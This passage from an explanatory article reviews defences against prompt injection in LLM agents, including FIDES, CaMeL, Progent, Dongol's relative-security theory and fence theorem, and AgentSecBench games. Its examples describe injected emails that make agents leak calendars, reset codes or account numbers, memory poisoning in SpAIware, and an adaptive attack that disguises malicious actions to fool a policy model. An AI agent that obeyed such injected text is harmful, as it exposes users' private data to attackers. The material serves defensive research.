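Averaged over the four environments, an agent with no protection completes about 84% of tasks, a basic agent subject to label checks completes about 42%, and FIDES, which is also subject to label checks, completes about 50%. Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than the basic agent. Its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than the unprotected agent's.

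Many of the failures are by design. Several banking tasks, for example, ask the agent to follow the instructions in a file, which is what an attacker would want it to do. In other cases, GPT-4o mixed up variable names or read untrusted data it didn't need. A better model makes fewer of these mistakes. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

Without checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent. With checks, Costa and colleagues counted no successful injections against any agent they tested, meaning that no attack broke the policy. They excluded a few cases that AgentDojo scored as successful attacks, including Slack messages that the policy allowed and attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions.

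*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. These figures come from OpenAI's o3 model, so they don't show that CaMeL's design reduces task completion less or adds fewer tokens than that of FIDES.

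Developers can already use FIDES, which Microsoft added to its Agent Framework in May 2026 (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). GitHub's command-line coding assistant also has experimental support for it with some tools.

### Noninterference and its exceptions

Even if a monitor enforces a policy perfectly, the system can still leak data if the policy is poor. A proof therefore needs a property that defines what the attacker must not achieve. The classical property for secrets is noninterference, which means that what an observer sees does not depend on secret data. A system violates it if the attacker could ever see a difference between two runs in which the attacker sends the same messages but the user's secrets differ.

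*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers every emailed meeting request with the user's availability. If the user is free on Monday in one run and on Tuesday in the other, the same request gets different replies, so the assistant violates noninterference even though it is working as intended.

The usual remedy is a release policy, which lists what the system may reveal. For the calendar assistant, it might permit sending the user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. Someone has to write a policy for every task that is broad enough for the agent to do the task but narrow enough to prevent leaks. Dongol also says that a release policy describes what the agent may reveal but doesn't isolate what a prompt injection adds.

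Costa and colleagues use explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference. It rules out copying secret data into something the attacker can see, but ignores what the attacker can infer from the agent's choice of calls. They consider noninterference too restrictive because enforcing it would block nearly every call with publicly visible effects once the agent could have read something secret.

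The difference matters when a secret influences the agent's decisions. In one of Dongol's examples, a quarantined model reads the user's private notes and an attacker's email. The agent then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so the message passes a check for private data. But an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, and the attacker then learns one bit. If the attacker could repeat this with 20 different yes-or-no questions, they could distinguish about a million possible secrets. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to prevent this by also tracking which data influenced each decision.

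### Relative security

Dongol's alternative, from November 2026, is to compare the real agent with an imaginary reference agent. Both follow the same plan, fixed before either reads any untrusted text, and both have the same runtime monitor. The reference agent's model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if the following holds for every two possible values *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> of the user's secrets:

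> If some input lets the attacker tell *s*<sub>1</sub> from *s*<sub>2</sub> in the real agent, then some input lets the attacker tell them apart in the reference agent.

The idea comes from research on processors that run instructions before determining whether they are needed. Attacks such as Spectre exploit this early execution to extract secrets, and researchers compare the processor with one that runs every instruction in order.

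In the Meeting Reply example, Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An attacker sends an email that doesn't request a meeting but contains the instruction "send your calendar", and the agent obeys. The attacker could have got the calendar from the reference agent by sending a genuine request, so this injection doesn't violate relative security.

In Reset Code, the agent can also read a private password-reset code. The attacker sends an email instructing it to include the code in its reply. No email would make the reference agent reveal that code, so the real agent isn't relatively secure. Nobody had to write a policy for either case, because the task without an injection determines what the agent may reveal.

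Dongol points out a loophole in the definition. Suppose an agent holds a four-digit code, reads one guess from a visitor and replies only whether it is right. A wrong guess rules out one of 10,000 codes. If an injection makes the agent send the code itself, this still satisfies the definition, because a visitor to the reference agent could have told any two codes apart by guessing one of them.

A stricter version, uniform relative security, closes the loophole. The reference agent's input must depend only on what the attacker sent to the real agent, not on the secrets. In the example, the reference agent therefore receives the same guess whatever the code is, and it gives the same reply for any two codes that don't match that guess. The real agent fails because it reveals which of the two codes it holds.

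Relative security limits only what an injection adds. If the plan itself sends Alice's medical records to strangers, the reference agent sends them too. A developer therefore also needs a limit on what the reference agent reveals, which is easier to prove because injections don't affect that agent. Dongol proves that any such limit carries over to a relatively secure agent.

### The fence theorem

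Suppose Alice asks her agent to summarize an email. The agent has already looked up her account number, and it can fetch web pages. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page on the attacker's website, with the account number at the end of the address. If the agent obeys, the attacker can read the number from the request.

Summarising an email doesn't require fetching web pages. The monitor can therefore withdraw the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. Dongol calls this a fence, and proves the following theorem:

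The agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor responds to the first untrusted text the agent reads by permanently withdrawing every tool that an injection could make the agent call.

The proof compares each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. The runs differ only in the injected calls, which the monitor always denies, and the attacker cannot see the denials. Removing the denied calls leaves a run of the reference agent with the same secrets, attacker input and visible messages, so the attacker learns nothing more from the real agent than from the reference agent. The same argument proves the uniform version.

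The theorem covers any way the model might interpret the attacker's text, but it has several conditions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call. An injected series of steps could instead put a secret into a variable that the plan later sends, and the fence wouldn't stop it.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. An injected call may contain secrets, but whether and when the model makes it can't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses. Nothing forces a real model to behave this way.
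- Trusted code runs the plan, and every tool call and every read of untrusted text goes through the monitor.
- The attacker can't see refused calls, for instance in an error message or a public log.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing.
- The attacker can't choose a tool's reply after seeing the agent's query, as the owner of a malicious search engine could.

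The basic theorem covers runs that end. For an agent that runs indefinitely, Dongol also assumes that the model doesn't go on obeying injections forever.

The monitor has to withdraw the tools before the agent reads the email. Otherwise, an injection can act before the tools are withdrawn and send data left over from an earlier task. The monitor can safely return the tools only in a fresh session, once the model has lost everything it retained from untrusted text. In an attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware, a web page or document made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory, which later conversations loaded. A monitor therefore has to treat that memory as untrusted text too.

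A fence would stop the agent from sending a summary to the manager, because the agent needs the sending tool after it has read the emails, when an injection could call the same tool. Dongol also analyses an agent with a quarantined model and tags like CaMeL's, in which the monitor blocks any outgoing message computed from private data. The monitor keeps the agent secure however the quarantined model behaves, provided the attacker can't see the contents of blocked messages, but it also blocks the honest reply.

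### Approving a tool or an exact call

Human approval lets an agent use a tool after the agent has read untrusted text, but the protection depends on what the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, an agent repeatedly reads an email, gets Alice's approval for a reply and sends it. The agent also holds private data, but no step of the plan sends it.

Suppose Alice's approval allows the next use of the sending tool. An attacker's email contains an instruction to send the attacker the private data, and the model obeys it after Alice has approved her reply but before the agent has sent it. The monitor allows the call because the tool is approved. That call uses up the approval, so the attacker gets the private data and Alice's reply is never sent.

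Now suppose Alice approves the exact call, including the text of her reply. An injected call can succeed only if it sends that same text. Dongol proves that the sending tool eventually sends every approved reply and nothing else. The proof covers any injection that tries to use that tool, and it assumes the model doesn't obey injections forever.

Even then, an attacker who can time the agent's steps learns a little, namely whether the private data is identical to the approved reply. If it is, the injected call goes through and the agent sends the reply one step early. The reference agent always sends the reply at the planned step, so the real agent is secure against an attacker who sees only the messages, but not against one who also sees their timing.

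### Verdicts on 25 agents

Dongol checked the whole theory in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, in about 31,600 lines. Anthropic's Claude models helped write the theorems and proofs, and Isabelle verified every proof. But a proof assistant can't determine whether the definitions describe real software.

The theory comes with verdicts on 25 small example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and six are secure only under a further assumption, such as that the attacker can't see refused calls. The table gives a selection:

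| Defence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The monitor withdraws the fetching tool at the first untrusted read | Secure |
| One message allowed, which the plan sends before reading the email | Secure against any injected message |
| One message allowed, which the plan sends after reading the email | Leaks, because an injection can use the allowance first |
| The agent may fetch only one listed web address | Secure against the two attacks modelled, but another attack leaks |
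| Marks around untrusted text tell the model not to obey it | Leaks, unless the model respects the marks |
| A fence, when an injection can change the plan's stored data | Leaks, unless the system discards the changes |

Many of the "secure" verdicts cover only the attack in the example. Meeting Reply is secure against "send your calendar", but Reset Code shows that a different injection can cause a leak once the agent has another secret. Verdicts with a wider scope, such as those that follow from the fence theorem, are more useful as guarantees.

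A "leaks" verdict needs only one successful attack, which gives developers a concrete test consisting of two secrets and an attacker's message that makes the agent behave differently for each. The verdict assumes the worst possible model, which can ignore the marks around untrusted text and treat the instructions inside like any others. The marks may still reduce attacks on real models, but they can't support a proof unless someone can show that the model doesn't follow marked instructions.

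### What these proofs leave out

Relative security concerns information, so it doesn't cover harmful actions that reveal nothing. If an injection makes an agent delete Alice's inbox, the attacker may learn nothing, so the agent can still count as relatively secure. A FIDES policy can cover this case by allowing deletion only when the call is trusted. A developer who cares about both secrets and actions needs to state a property for each.

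The definition also requires a fixed plan for the reference agent to follow, so it does not cover an ordinary agent that chooses each call after reading the result of the last one. Nor does it test whether the plan is correct. If the planning model misunderstands a request and plans to email a private file to the wrong person, the reference agent will do the same, and the comparison will not detect the mistake.

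Dongol leaves out side channels, such as information that leaks through the size of network traffic, but they are a practical problem for these systems. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels against it, one of which uses an error the attacker triggers.

An attacker can also still make the agent write misleading text, such as the report in the earlier example that a fake invoice is genuine. Preventing this is explicitly outside CaMeL's goals.

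These guarantees don't cover jailbreaks because CaMeL, FIDES and Dongol's framework all treat the user's request as trusted. They protect the user from other people's text but don't stop a user from asking for help with a weapon. The assumption can also fail when the user is honest, because the system labels a malicious passage as trusted if an attacker persuades the user to paste it into the chat.

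A monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, because neither the real agent nor the reference agent can then reveal anything. A proof of relative security therefore has to come with separate evidence that the agent still completes its tasks.

Removing a tool can stop an agent from being relatively secure, even if the attacker learns no more than before. Suppose the plan emails a report to the attacker by design, and an injection sends the same report through a web request. The injection reveals nothing more, so the agent is relatively secure. If the developer then disables email, the reference agent no longer reveals the report but the injected web request still does, so the agent is no longer relatively secure.

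### Three games for agents

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, put similar requirements into the form of security games. The attacker controls a document or a tool's output but can't change the user's request, the system prompt or the policy. Each game has its own winning condition:

- **Instruction integrity:** a document tells the model to print a marker, and the attacker wins if the marker appears in the reply.
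- **Retrieval confidentiality:** the model receives a record that the user isn't authorised to see, and the attacker wins if a secret code from that record appears in the reply.
- **Capability integrity:** a tool's output asks for a forbidden action, and the attacker wins if the model proposes it.

They compare each attack with a harmless version of the same input:

> Advantage = Pr[violation with the attacker's text] − Pr[violation with harmless text]

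A secure agent keeps this difference below a stated *ε* for every efficient attacker, as long as both inputs contain the same permitted information. Subtracting a baseline can hide failures, as in Villa and colleagues' definition. For example, an agent that reveals the secret code in every reply has an advantage of zero.

Alpay and Alpay tested two very small models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. In the confidentiality game, the undefended models revealed the code in 3 of 16 attacks. Putting markers around the untrusted text and telling the models to treat it as data raised this to 9 of 16. When the unauthorised record was removed before the models saw it, they never revealed the code. In the capability game, removing the forbidden action from the tool's output cut successful attacks from 15 of 16 to none.

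The zeros are unsurprising, since a model can hardly repeat a code it has never seen. The test also looked only for exact strings, so it would have missed a paraphrased secret. But the experiment illustrates the difference between asking a model to ignore information and withholding it.

Alpay and Alpay also prove a bound for forbidden actions that the software carries out. Let *q* be the probability that the forbidden request stays visible to the model, *δ* the highest probability that the model proposes the action when the request isn't visible, and *r* the highest probability that a final check misses a forbidden proposal. Then:

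> Pr[forbidden action carried out] ≤ *r* × (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *δ*)

With *q* = 0.1, *δ* = 0 and *r* = 0.01, the bound is one in 1,000. This bound holds against an attacker only if *r* applies to every forbidden call the attacker could cause, not just to the average one. If the final check is correct code that compares each call with a complete list of permitted calls, *r* is zero and so is the bound, whatever the model outputs.

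### An adaptive test of a monitor

Researchers have mostly tested systems like CaMeL and FIDES against fixed sets of attacks. The same method had made twelve defences look stronger than they were, until Nasr and colleagues broke them. Narisetty and colleagues therefore tested Progent, the policy system that can change its rules during a task, with an adaptive attack. Progent's monitor is ordinary code, but a language model writes and updates the rules. The attack targeted that model by presenting the malicious action as a harmless and necessary step.

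On average over three runs, Progent reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But the agent's task completion rate under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

This evidence is limited. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle. They tested one defence on one weak seven-billion-parameter model, using a single handwritten attack template. They acknowledge that disguising the action may have made the instruction less persuasive to the agent, so the low rate could reflect a weak attack. They also didn't search automatically for better attacks or test an attack that uses only calls the rules already permit, which a monitor would let through even if it enforced its rules perfectly.
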